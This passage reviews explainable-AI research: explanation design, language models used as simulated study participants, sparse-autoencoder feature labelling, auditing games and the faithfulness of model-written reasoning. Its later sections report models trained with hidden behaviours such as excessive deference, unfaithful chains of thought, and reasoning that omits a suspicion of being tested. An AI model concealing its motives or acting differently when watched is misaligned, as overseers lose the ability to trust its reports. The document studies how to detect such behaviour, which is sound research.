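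Some of Liao and colleagues' interviewees wanted something similar. One, who worked on a tool for doctors, criticised explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", saying that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that decision. The interviewee also said that users who hope to counter their own biases may want both positive and negative evidence.

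Experiments on overreliance give the idea some support, but also a reason for caution. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting each possible verdict on a beer review, people relied less on wrong advice but were no more accurate overall. Participants still saw a recommendation, so the result doesn't show how people would do without one.

Evaluative AI could also lose most of the model's benefit by withholding its recommendation when the model is much better than the person, as in the fake-review task. It makes more sense when the person knows things the model doesn't, as a loan officer may about an unusual applicant. But officers might learn to add up the evidence on each side and treat the total as a recommendation. Researchers running a trial would need to check for this by recording which evidence people look at before they decide.

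### Finding out what people already think

An explanation may fail because it refers to things that recipients don't consider relevant. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, try to prevent this by first finding out people's mental models, their own ideas of how something works. Their procedure, MIND-X, has six steps:

1. Train or choose the model that needs explaining.
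2. Interview people about how they would do the task themselves.
3. Have a language model describe the output in terms of the ideas from the interviews.
4. Decide what the explanations are for, such as trust or simplicity.
5. Have a language model adapt them to that purpose and audience.
6. Test the results on people.

The researchers tested this approach on a classifier that detects fake reviews. Ten interviewees said they judge whether a review is genuine by looking for details of real experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and a possible motive for lying. The researchers put these ideas into the prompts for a language model, which wrote the explanations. Then 166 people assessed these explanations and a standard display that highlights the words that mattered most to the classifier. Participants found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and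 persuasive, and felt they helped more with decisions.

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. The explanation that drew on the interviews was also the only one written in sentences, so its higher ratings might come from the sentences alone. A third version, written by the same language model without the interview findings, would have separated the two effects. The study also mostly measured people's impressions, which were a poor guide in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

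Faithfulness is a more serious problem. Naveed and colleagues argue that highlighted words are unhelpful because they often reflect statistical patterns the classifier has learned rather than anything people would consider evidence of a fake review. But if the classifier relied on those patterns, an explanation that the story is incoherent may give a person's reason for distrusting the review rather than the classifier's. The explanation would then resemble the bank's letter about low income. People would find it convincing even when the classifier was wrong, which would make the mistake harder to catch.

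Naveed and colleagues openly state a different aim: they want an explanation that people can use in their own reasoning, and don't judge it mainly by how closely it matches the model. That may be enough for a shopper who wants advice on reading reviews, but a seller whose genuine review has disappeared needs to know what the classifier did. MIND-X could serve both if it added a check, such as removing the supposedly incoherent passage and seeing whether the classifier's output changes.

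### When people don't want an explanation

All these procedures assume that somebody will read the result. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) question this assumption using Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory of information-seeking. According to the theory, people estimate whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. They seek it if they expect a benefit, avoid it if they expect harm and otherwise ignore it.

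These estimates can be too high or too low. Someone who overestimates her control over events may keep asking why a system forecasts a bad result, even though nothing she learns could change it. Someone who finds bad news upsetting may skip the risks section of a financial plan. People who think a system is usually right, or that they already understand it, may see no reason to read its explanations.

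Decision theory measures what an explanation is worth, whereas this theory concerns what people expect it to be worth before they see it, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier loan example, recommendations were nearly always right for ordinary applications but usually wrong for unusual ones. An officer who opens the explanations for twenty ordinary applications in a row gains almost nothing, and may reasonably stop opening them before an unusual application arrives. The bank might do better to show explanations only for unusual applications.

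Beretta and Rinzivillo focus particularly on AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. An explanation before the agent starts may overload the user, one during the work may distract her, and one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. They report no experiment and leave the best timing open. Their theory could also be hard to refute, since a researcher can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by choosing which of the three estimates was decisive. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's estimates before seeing whether they open the explanation.

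### More frameworks than tests

Designers now have plenty of guidance to choose from. Researchers have published at least 73 papers on XAI frameworks, and Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, found 330 design principles in only 35 papers. Reviews of this literature often add more guidance. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) examines 65 user studies and extends the existing frameworks. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, review how researchers present explanations to users, then introduce a platform to guide designers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes that most work in the field develops new methods, taxonomies or frameworks for evaluation, then proposes its own design framework.

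Hughes and colleagues sorted the 330 principles into 43 categories, so many of them must overlap. This may be because designers keep running into the same problems, or because they read the same papers. Even a principle that many researchers repeat still needs evidence that it helps anyone. Miller's criticism of computer scientists for trusting their own intuition applies equally to designers who do the same.

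Some of the guidance may also go unused. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues found eleven studies that had involved users in developing XAI tools for hospitals. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 healthcare studies that evaluated explanations with users. The two reviews had different criteria, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but researchers seem to consult doctors more often about a finished explanation than about what to build.

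Testing a whole framework is difficult because it guides a team of designers, and teams differ in skill. Researchers would have to recruit many teams, give them all the same model and the same kind of users, ask only some of them to follow the framework, and then compare how well users decide with each team's explanations. Testing a single step is easier. For MIND-X, it would take one more group of participants, who would read explanations that the language model wrote without the interviews.

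## Can a simulated recipient replace a study with people?

Much of the guidance for designers goes untested because every comparison needs another group of participants. If a program responded to explanations as people do, a researcher could run the comparison overnight, as she already can when comparing faithfulness scores. Some researchers have built simulated recipients from psychological theory, some have trained a program to do the participants' task, and others have asked a language model the study's questions.

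### A theory of how people read heatmaps

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) assumes that people think about an AI much as they think about another person. Without an explanation, people expect the AI to decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible decision, and lean towards the decision whose explanation is most similar.

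For an image x, a heatmap e and a possible label c, the theory says that a person's belief that the AI chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / [sum of the same product over all the labels]

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ [1 − similarity of e to the person's own heatmap for c])

P(c | x) is what people expect before they see the heatmap. The similarity is 1 if both heatmaps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ sets how quickly a heatmap loses influence as it becomes less similar, and is the only number the researchers fitted to people's answers.

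Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill, and before seeing the heatmap, people give a 70% chance that the AI said "toaster" and a 30% chance that it said "quill". The heatmap's similarity to the one they would draw for the quill is 0.8, and its similarity to the one they would draw for the toaster is 0.2. If λ is 2, seeing the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(2 × (0.8 − 0.2)), or about 3.3, which raises its chance from 30% to 59%.

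Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which the AI had misclassified 59. One group of 41 people predicted which of two labels the AI had given each photograph, and another 46 did the same with a heatmap. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps improved predictions by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. The theory predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2.

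Across the photographs, the rank correlation between the theory's predictions and people's answers was 0.86. The researchers hadn't preregistered this calculation, though all six hypotheses they did preregister held up. Some of the agreement must come from the starting beliefs, which they measured in people viewing the same photographs. But the full theory predicted answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone.

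This method still needs people to supply the starting beliefs and the outlines, but a researcher could then reuse the outlines to predict how people would read any other heatmap of the same photographs. However, Yang and colleagues tried only one kind of heatmap. People also can't outline regions of a credit file, so extending the theory to loans would require a measure of how similar two lists of reasons seem to a loan officer.

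The heatmaps came from Bayesian teaching, which uses a model of a learner to choose what to show. The program calculates how likely the learner is to reach the right conclusion from each possible set of examples, and favours the sets with the highest probability. Suppose a bank wants to teach a new officer that its model refuses applicants with both high debt and a low income, but accepts those with only one of these problems. Seeing three refused applicants with both problems would leave her unsure which one mattered. She would learn much more from seeing one applicant with only high debt, one with only a low income and one with both.

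The chosen examples can only be as good as the model of the learner. Yang and colleagues report that a 2021 version of Bayesian teaching used a neural network as the learner, and that its predictions correlated only weakly with people's judgements.

### Programs that learn the participants' task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, use a machine-learning model as a stand-in for participants, without modelling human psychology. In their method, SimEvals, the researcher decides what participants would see and what question they would answer, then generates many examples with the correct answers. She trains the model on these and measures its accuracy on new ones. She repeats this for each explanation method to find out how much each explanation reveals about the answer.

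Chen and colleagues compared the trained program with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, using human results from Hase and Bansal's experiment. The second was to say whether raising one feature would raise the output. The third was to detect whether somebody had replaced missing ages in the training data with the average age. For the second and third tasks, they recruited 20 crowdworkers per explanation. Anchors explains an output with a rule, and a GAM is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

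| Task | Explanation | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

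In every task, people did best with the methods that worked best for the program. The simulation would have led a researcher to drop SHAP for the second task and keep it for the third. It also showed that ten cases were too few to detect the data error reliably, so Chen and colleagues gave people graphs of 1,000 cases.

Smaller differences did not carry over to people. On the second task, SHAP made the program slightly more accurate than no explanation, but people were less accurate with it (41% compared with 49%, a difference that could be due to chance). People may have assumed that a positive SHAP value meant that raising the feature would raise the output. The program started without that assumption and learned from hundreds or thousands of correct answers.

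SimEvals roughly puts decision theory's ideal agent into practice, so it measures the information in an explanation but not whether people will use it. The program can do as well with 1,000 rows of numbers as with a clear graph. A low score is more informative than a high one, because people are unlikely to find an answer that a well-trained program can't. But a loan officer who knows something about the applicant's trade that isn't in the data might still use an explanation that the program could not.

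*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing user study on fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This agreement is weak support for replacing the user study with a simulation, because small samples could have led both to miss a real difference.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also train a program, but they hide the explanations when they test it. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model from examples of its outputs, with or without explanations. They measure the value of the explanations by how much they improve the student's accuracy on new cases. Hiding the explanations during testing, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment, prevents them from simply giving away the output. When Pruthi and colleagues used explanations that marked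 the first words of a film review if the teacher classified it as positive and the next words if it classified it as negative, the students' accuracy did not reliably improve.

After training on 1,000 reviews, one student model matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations, 91.3% with LIME, and 93.9% with the words the teacher gave the most attention, a quantity the network computes internally. Attention ranked first for most of the students, and LIME usually did much worse. However, LIME scored highest on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, perhaps because those measures involve deleting words, much as LIME does.

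Pruthi and colleagues then tried the same procedure on 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the teacher's output for 20 reviews without them. People who had seen attention explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for randomly chosen words. None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment didn't support the students' ranking, but with about ten people per method, it was too small to refute it. The students had also studied at least 25 times as many reviews, and in some versions the training procedure pushed their own attention towards the highlighted words, which can't be done with people.

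*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises explanations for teaching a student model. The explanations may then suit the student's way of learning, which may have little in common with a person's. Artificial recipients can also disagree with each other. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a trained student with a judge that reads an explanation and immediately makes a prediction. For feature attributions put into words with a template, the correlation between the two evaluations was weak or negative.

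### Language models as participants

A language model can answer a study's questions without training on the task, as one did in Hullman and colleagues' audit of training data. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the questions from an experiment with people. The human participants had read causal or counterfactual explanations of an app's verdicts on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted new verdicts and said how confident they felt.

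The two best language models reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical results. All seven models matched people best when predicting verdicts and worst when predicting confidence. The smaller of two Llama models agreed with people more than the larger one, so size did not reliably predict agreement. Averaging several answers to each question usually improved the match, but it also removes the variation expected between people.

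*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations, and cites this study as evidence that such simulations tend to agree with people. One replayed experiment is weak evidence for a method, but *ConSim* describes the simulations as an approximation that could justify a later human study and doesn't claim that they replace one.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a broader test of whether models rank explanations in the same order as people. It used 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

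| What people did in the study | What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Said whether they would watch a recommended film | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learned to predict blood alcohol | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Classified cases, with or without an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improved a medical model by editing its data | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Rated plans for overturning a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

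The averages are all positive, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. A program that ranked three conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time and match the human order exactly one time in six. The human order is also uncertain, though Kenny and colleagues treat it as fixed when calculating their margins of error. In the blood-alcohol study, people's accuracy was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and a repeat might well put the conditions in a different order.

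The figure for loans instead measures how consistently a language model preferred plans that required smaller changes. People's preference for such plans was only moderate, so the models with the highest correlations (up to 0.76) don't necessarily match people best.

Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which a ranking will survive a model's errors. Let μ be people's average result with an explanation and ε the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The model will put explanations i and j in the right order if

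|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

If a model rates every explanation exactly one point too high, its ranking is still correct. But if it overrates fluent explanations more than clumsy ones, the ranking may be wrong unless people also see a big difference between them. Researchers can't check this for a new explanation without the human results that the simulation was meant to replace. Collecting more answers from the model doesn't help, because it only makes the model's ranking more stable.

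Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, got a correlation of −0.5 on the task of improving a medical model. Kenny and colleagues analysed that task and found that models had trouble interpreting the information and learning from earlier attempts. The simulation also failed on a second classification task, which used short biographies, because the models did so well without advice that explanations had little room to help. This problem is likely to grow as language models improve. Kenny and colleagues left the biography task out of the main results.

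Studies outside XAI have found similar faults. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a replication of classic experiments in which simulated participants were more accurate than real ones. It also cites a test in which only one of several models showed economists being less swayed than laypeople by a question's framing. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. People's and language models' answers then differed noticeably, even when the model was CENTAUR, which was trained on the results of psychological experiments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgements.

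### Predicting what people will say

A researcher can also train a program to predict the ratings people give, without simulating a whole participant. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 people rate explanations of image classifiers from 20 methods, then trained a network on the ratings. The raters first judged whether each explanation matched how they would explain the label, then answered questions about trust and ease of understanding. The resulting score, PASTA, is therefore mostly an automatic measure of plausibility, and Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest using it alongside a faithfulness score.

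In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), language models predicted which of three levels people's average rating of a counterfactual explanation fell into. Without training on the ratings, the best model was right 63% of the time on one set of test cases and 59% on another. Training raised accuracy on the second set to 81%, but that set contained only six explanations, which the researchers had picked by hand.

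Predicting ratings was harder in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a program that withholds a prediction if people would probably find its explanation poor. They tested it on 1,050 SHAP explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal, each rated by five people who knew the sport. Given one explanation that people had rated well and one they had rated badly, the program scored the good one higher 64% of the time, compared with 53% for an adapted version of PASTA and 50% for chance. The researchers had already removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly.

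The same program scored between 67% and 99% on five datasets in which the researchers had used rules to simulate human judgements. These simulated judgements depended partly on faithfulness and stability, which the program received as inputs. Anyone who had seen only the simulated results would have greatly overestimated how well the program predicts people's judgements.

Even a perfect predictor of ratings would inherit their weakness as a guide to how well people do with an explanation.

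### Matching people's mistakes

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a language model can stand in for people. Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. They accept all 80 and catch 4 of the 20 mistakes, so they are correct 84% of the time. A language model accepts 68 of the right recommendations and catches 16 of the mistakes, so it is also correct 84% of the time. But the officers follow 80% of the wrong advice, while the model follows 20%. An explanation that corrected the officers' overreliance might look useless in the simulation, because the model rarely follows wrong advice to begin with.

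A trustworthy simulated recipient must therefore make the errors that people are known to make when given the same cases and explanations. Earlier experiments provide many tests. Random highlighting should make it follow a model more often, as it did for people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. Seeing how a price model works should make it worse at correcting the model's price for the flat with three bathrooms. The researcher should change the materials before testing, because a pass shows little if it results from training data that describes these experiments.

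Yang and colleagues' theory comes closest to meeting this condition. It predicts answers for each photograph, and its predictions covered heatmaps that misled people as well as those that helped. In Kenny and colleagues' test, four of the 14 models reproduced the finding that people were less accurate with advice that included highlighted features than with no advice. That is encouraging, but the comparison used overall accuracy, so it can't show whether people and models made mistakes on the same cases.

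Language models may also lack some of the causes of human error. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely on an AI partly because checking an explanation takes effort. A language model receives the whole explanation in its prompt and is under no pressure to move on to other applicants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise judged it unrealistic to replace people with simulations that leave out cognitive biases.

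A simulated recipient can still help a researcher rule out explanations that are unlikely to work. If a trained program learns nothing from an explanation after thousands of examples, and the task needs no outside knowledge, she can reasonably drop that explanation. A language model's failure to benefit from an explanation is weaker grounds for dropping it, particularly if the model can do the task unaided. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to compare clearly different kinds of explanation, trying more than one model, and then piloting the best candidates with people.

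A good result with a simulated recipient doesn't show that an explanation will work for people, because the simulation may have used information that people would overlook or misread. Choosing the best of many candidates makes this problem worse, since the winner is likely to be one whose score overstates how well it works for people. If a bank tried 200 explanation designs on a language model, it would still need to test the winner on loan officers and compare it with a dummy explanation and with no explanation.

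## Does the same split run through research on language models?

Language models can stand in for the people who receive explanations, but people also want the models themselves explained. Attributions and counterfactuals work best when a model turns a few dozen inputs into one number, whereas a language model may take in thousands of words and produce hundreds more. Much of the research on language models therefore studies either what happens inside the network or the text the model produces to explain its output.

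Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its internal activity. They look for features and circuits. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something in the text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a positive tone, rather than an input such as income. A circuit is a group of components that do a job together. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its components find an earlier "A", and others pick up whatever came after it.

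Such explanations are usually meant for other researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and says that mechanistic interpretability aims at theorists. A good explanation for theorists should help them predict and change what the network does.

A model's written reasons, by contrast, can be shown to anyone who uses it. They include the chain of thought, the series of steps a model writes before its answer, and explanations it writes afterwards. Users read them to decide whether to accept an answer. Safety researchers read them, or have another model read them, for signs of trouble.

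### Scoring labels without people

A sparse autoencoder can split a model's activity into far more features than anyone could inspect, so researchers use language models to label the features and score the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one such procedure. A program records how active a feature is at each token (a word or part of a word) in 50,000 short passages. GPT-4 receives five of the passages with the strongest activity and writes a label, for example "names of bridges". GPT-3.5 then receives the label and ten other passages, half chosen at random, and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

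This is a simulatability test in which a language model takes the person's place. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the test with three other scores.

| Score | What the scoring model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the feature's activity at every token |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label |
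| Purity | Rates how well passages fit the label, to see whether the strongest activity belongs to that concept alone |

Researchers use these scores to decide which type of autoencoder finds more understandable features. Van der Ben and colleagues varied four things that shouldn't affect that comparison much: the collection of texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the label and the label's wording. Together, these affected every score more than the type of autoencoder did, in both language models they studied. On the smaller model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best features in one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Some of the variation between text collections may be genuine, since a feature for computer code will look meaningless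 in an encyclopedia, but that can't explain why two random draws from the same collection disagree.

A score can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website about such features. The site crops most of its positive examples so that the strongest activity falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, and never uses the label, reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read the label. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on the reconstruction, and it still reached 0.969.

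The language models probably weren't relying on the middle-token rule, because they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The labels also contain real information. When Chen removed the cue from a simulation test, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The result still undermines the practice of reporting a score without a dummy rule's score for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues had used randomised networks to expose a similar weakness in heatmaps eight years earlier.

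People have occasionally done the scoring themselves. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the procedure on 30 features. GPT-5-mini matched 97.3% of their predictions, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.74. This supports using a language model for the scoring, but it doesn't show that anyone can do something useful with the labels.

### Do auditors find more?

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour video sessions in which participants practised with a tool that lists a classifier's features, then spent 30 minutes studying a model that sorts news articles. They looked for features associated with the "Sports" label and for those associated with mistakes. The researchers kept the evaluation open-ended so that participants could explore freely. Sessions like these show how people use a tool, but measuring how much it helps requires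 a comparison with people who don't have it.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly made that kind of comparison with AI agents instead of people. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether an auditor finds it more often with a given tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, with hidden behaviours such as excessive deference to users, and had a language model investigate them. The auditor did best with tools that sent the audited model a wide variety of prompts and collected its responses. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders added little.

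Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but didn't improve the auditor's results. The auditor used them too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Hullman and colleagues' auditor also used hardly any of the information in its feature descriptions. Decision theory distinguishes what an explanation contains from what its recipient does with it, and this distinction is evidently needed even when the recipient is a machine.

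Hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model may be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, the input names "max" and "min" misled Gemma-3-27B when it described a function called randomNum. The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

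The researchers made a test from thousands of such experiments. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. It made these estimates with and without each of three tools for reading internal activity: a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of model that describe the activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions. This finding is more credible because members of the team had helped to develop two of the three tools.

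Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these tools do better in auditing games because a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model often shows up as a concept that is active inside the network but absent from the prompt. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually in the prompt already. The tools generally described both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, an explicit statement of the causal link appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. Without that connection, an auditor can't use their output to answer a contrastive question.

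Defenders of the tools reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four published cases where a tool had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to be conclusive. The researchers' main test excluded interventions, such as changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect, because intervening comes close to running the experiment the predictor is meant to forecast. Research on circuits relies heavily on interventions, so the negative result applies to reading a network's activity, not to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

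### Another divided field

Mechanistic interpretability has also had a problem with separate communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 to distinguish his work on image classifiers from heatmaps, which studies like Adebayo and colleagues' had criticized. The approach was new in research on image classifiers, but its followers later moved on to language models, whose insides researchers in language processing had been studying since about 2016.

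The newcomers often came from outside the field, many because they feared AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that the older community didn't read, and that community complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many of the older researchers have since adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because students and funders like it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash but finds that academics haven't widely adopted the term.

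Both of these communities are technical, so the split between them differs from the one between computer science and social science. But it repeats part of the field's earlier history, when researchers who set out to explain deep learning had weak links to the work on expert systems.

Williams and colleagues want to bring in philosophers. In one of their examples, autoencoders can split a feature into finer ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Researchers tend to see this as a defect because they assume that a network has one true set of features. Philosophers of science have long accepted that a biologist may study cells or whole organs, depending on the question, and researchers could likewise study networks at different levels of detail. A set of features would then be good or bad for a particular purpose, much as Buchholz argues about explanations in general.

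Their best evidence that philosophy can change experiments comes from research on introspection in language models. Early studies measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model might reach accurate statements by inference, as an outside observer could, without any special access to its own workings. This led to a stricter test, in which a model has to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data about that behaviour.

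Critics could answer that Williams and colleagues, who concede that few papers in mechanistic interpretability have engaged with philosophy so far, chose the successes. The philosophy they recommend also covers only part of what the social-science approach offers. It deals with what a mechanism, a representation or a lie is, but hardly at all with what a recipient will take from an explanation. The experiments with auditors suggest that this omission matters, even in a field that writes mainly for its own members.

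### Testing the reasons a model writes

Researchers can check a model's written explanation by planting a cue in the question. They add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. The test gives a clear result, but only about planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted cues but only 2 on ordinary questions.

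Other tests have limits too. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used self-consistency checks and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and reasons each time it receives the same input. Asking for an explanation can also lower the model's accuracy. Faithfulness tests designed for a classifier with fixed outputs don't account for either problem.

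Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different approach. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and they measure

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations from 18 models helped observers predict those models' answers to follow-up cases. The questions covered matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and the follow-up cases usually differed from the originals in one or two details. The observers were five language models, some of them also among the 18. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved. If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a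 possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

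Whether this measures faithfulness depends on the definition. As in the postcode example, an explanation can fit a model's outputs without describing how the model works. The gain is best read as a useful measure of how much the explanation reveals about the model's behaviour.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. They conclude that models have some special access to themselves. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test based on the philosophers' objection and found no sign of such access, since another model trained on the same data predicted just as well. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Karvonen's experiment used two small models and trained them to answer yes or no.

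People can also benefit from written reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked participants to predict how a "robot", in fact GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation. Both people and language models predicted better with the explanation. A chain of thought helped the language models no more than a short justification written after the answer. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants always made their first predictions without the explanation, so some of their improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time.

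### Why fluency makes things harder

LIME's odd evidence for atheism, such as the word "Posting", was a clue that the classifier was flawed. LIME computed this evidence from the classifier's outputs, so a strange classifier tended to get a strange explanation. A language model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by producing text that resembles what people write. If a bank used a language model to judge applications, and the model refused somebody because of a quirk in the layout of her file, it could still write a sensible paragraph attributing the refusal to her debt.

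Written reasons therefore tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns, so readers can learn little about the model from how convincing the reasons sound. Convincing explanations also give people less reason to look closely than clumsy ones do.

Some earlier results fit this account. People trusted Naveed and colleagues' written explanations more than highlighted words, and Bansal and colleagues' written arguments didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* isolates fluency better than either study. When a language model rewrote the most important piece of evidence as smooth prose, another model's predictions hardly improved, whereas plain templates that quoted whole sentences of evidence helped much more. Because a model made the predictions, this result shows that fluency adds little information,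 but evidence about its effect on people's trust has to come from the other studies.

Developers are cautious about written reasoning. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports using interpretability tools to look for things the model had not put into words, such as a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the written reasoning as complete, though according to Karvonen and colleagues it presents most of the tools' findings with warnings about how far to trust them. Karvonen and colleagues also found cases in ordinary use where a visible chain of thought was unfaithful. A chain of thought can be useful evidence about what a model is doing, but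 if it doesn't mention a motive, that is only weak evidence that the motive is absent.

### When the recipient is another model

Explanations are now often given to language models. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put worked examples with explanations into a model's prompt and measured whether it then answered new questions better. It often did on classification tasks. Choosing the model's most faithful explanations of its own answers brought only small gains on average, and two measures of faithfulness often gave their highest scores to different explanations. An explanation's usefulness and its faithfulness can differ for a language model, as they do for people.

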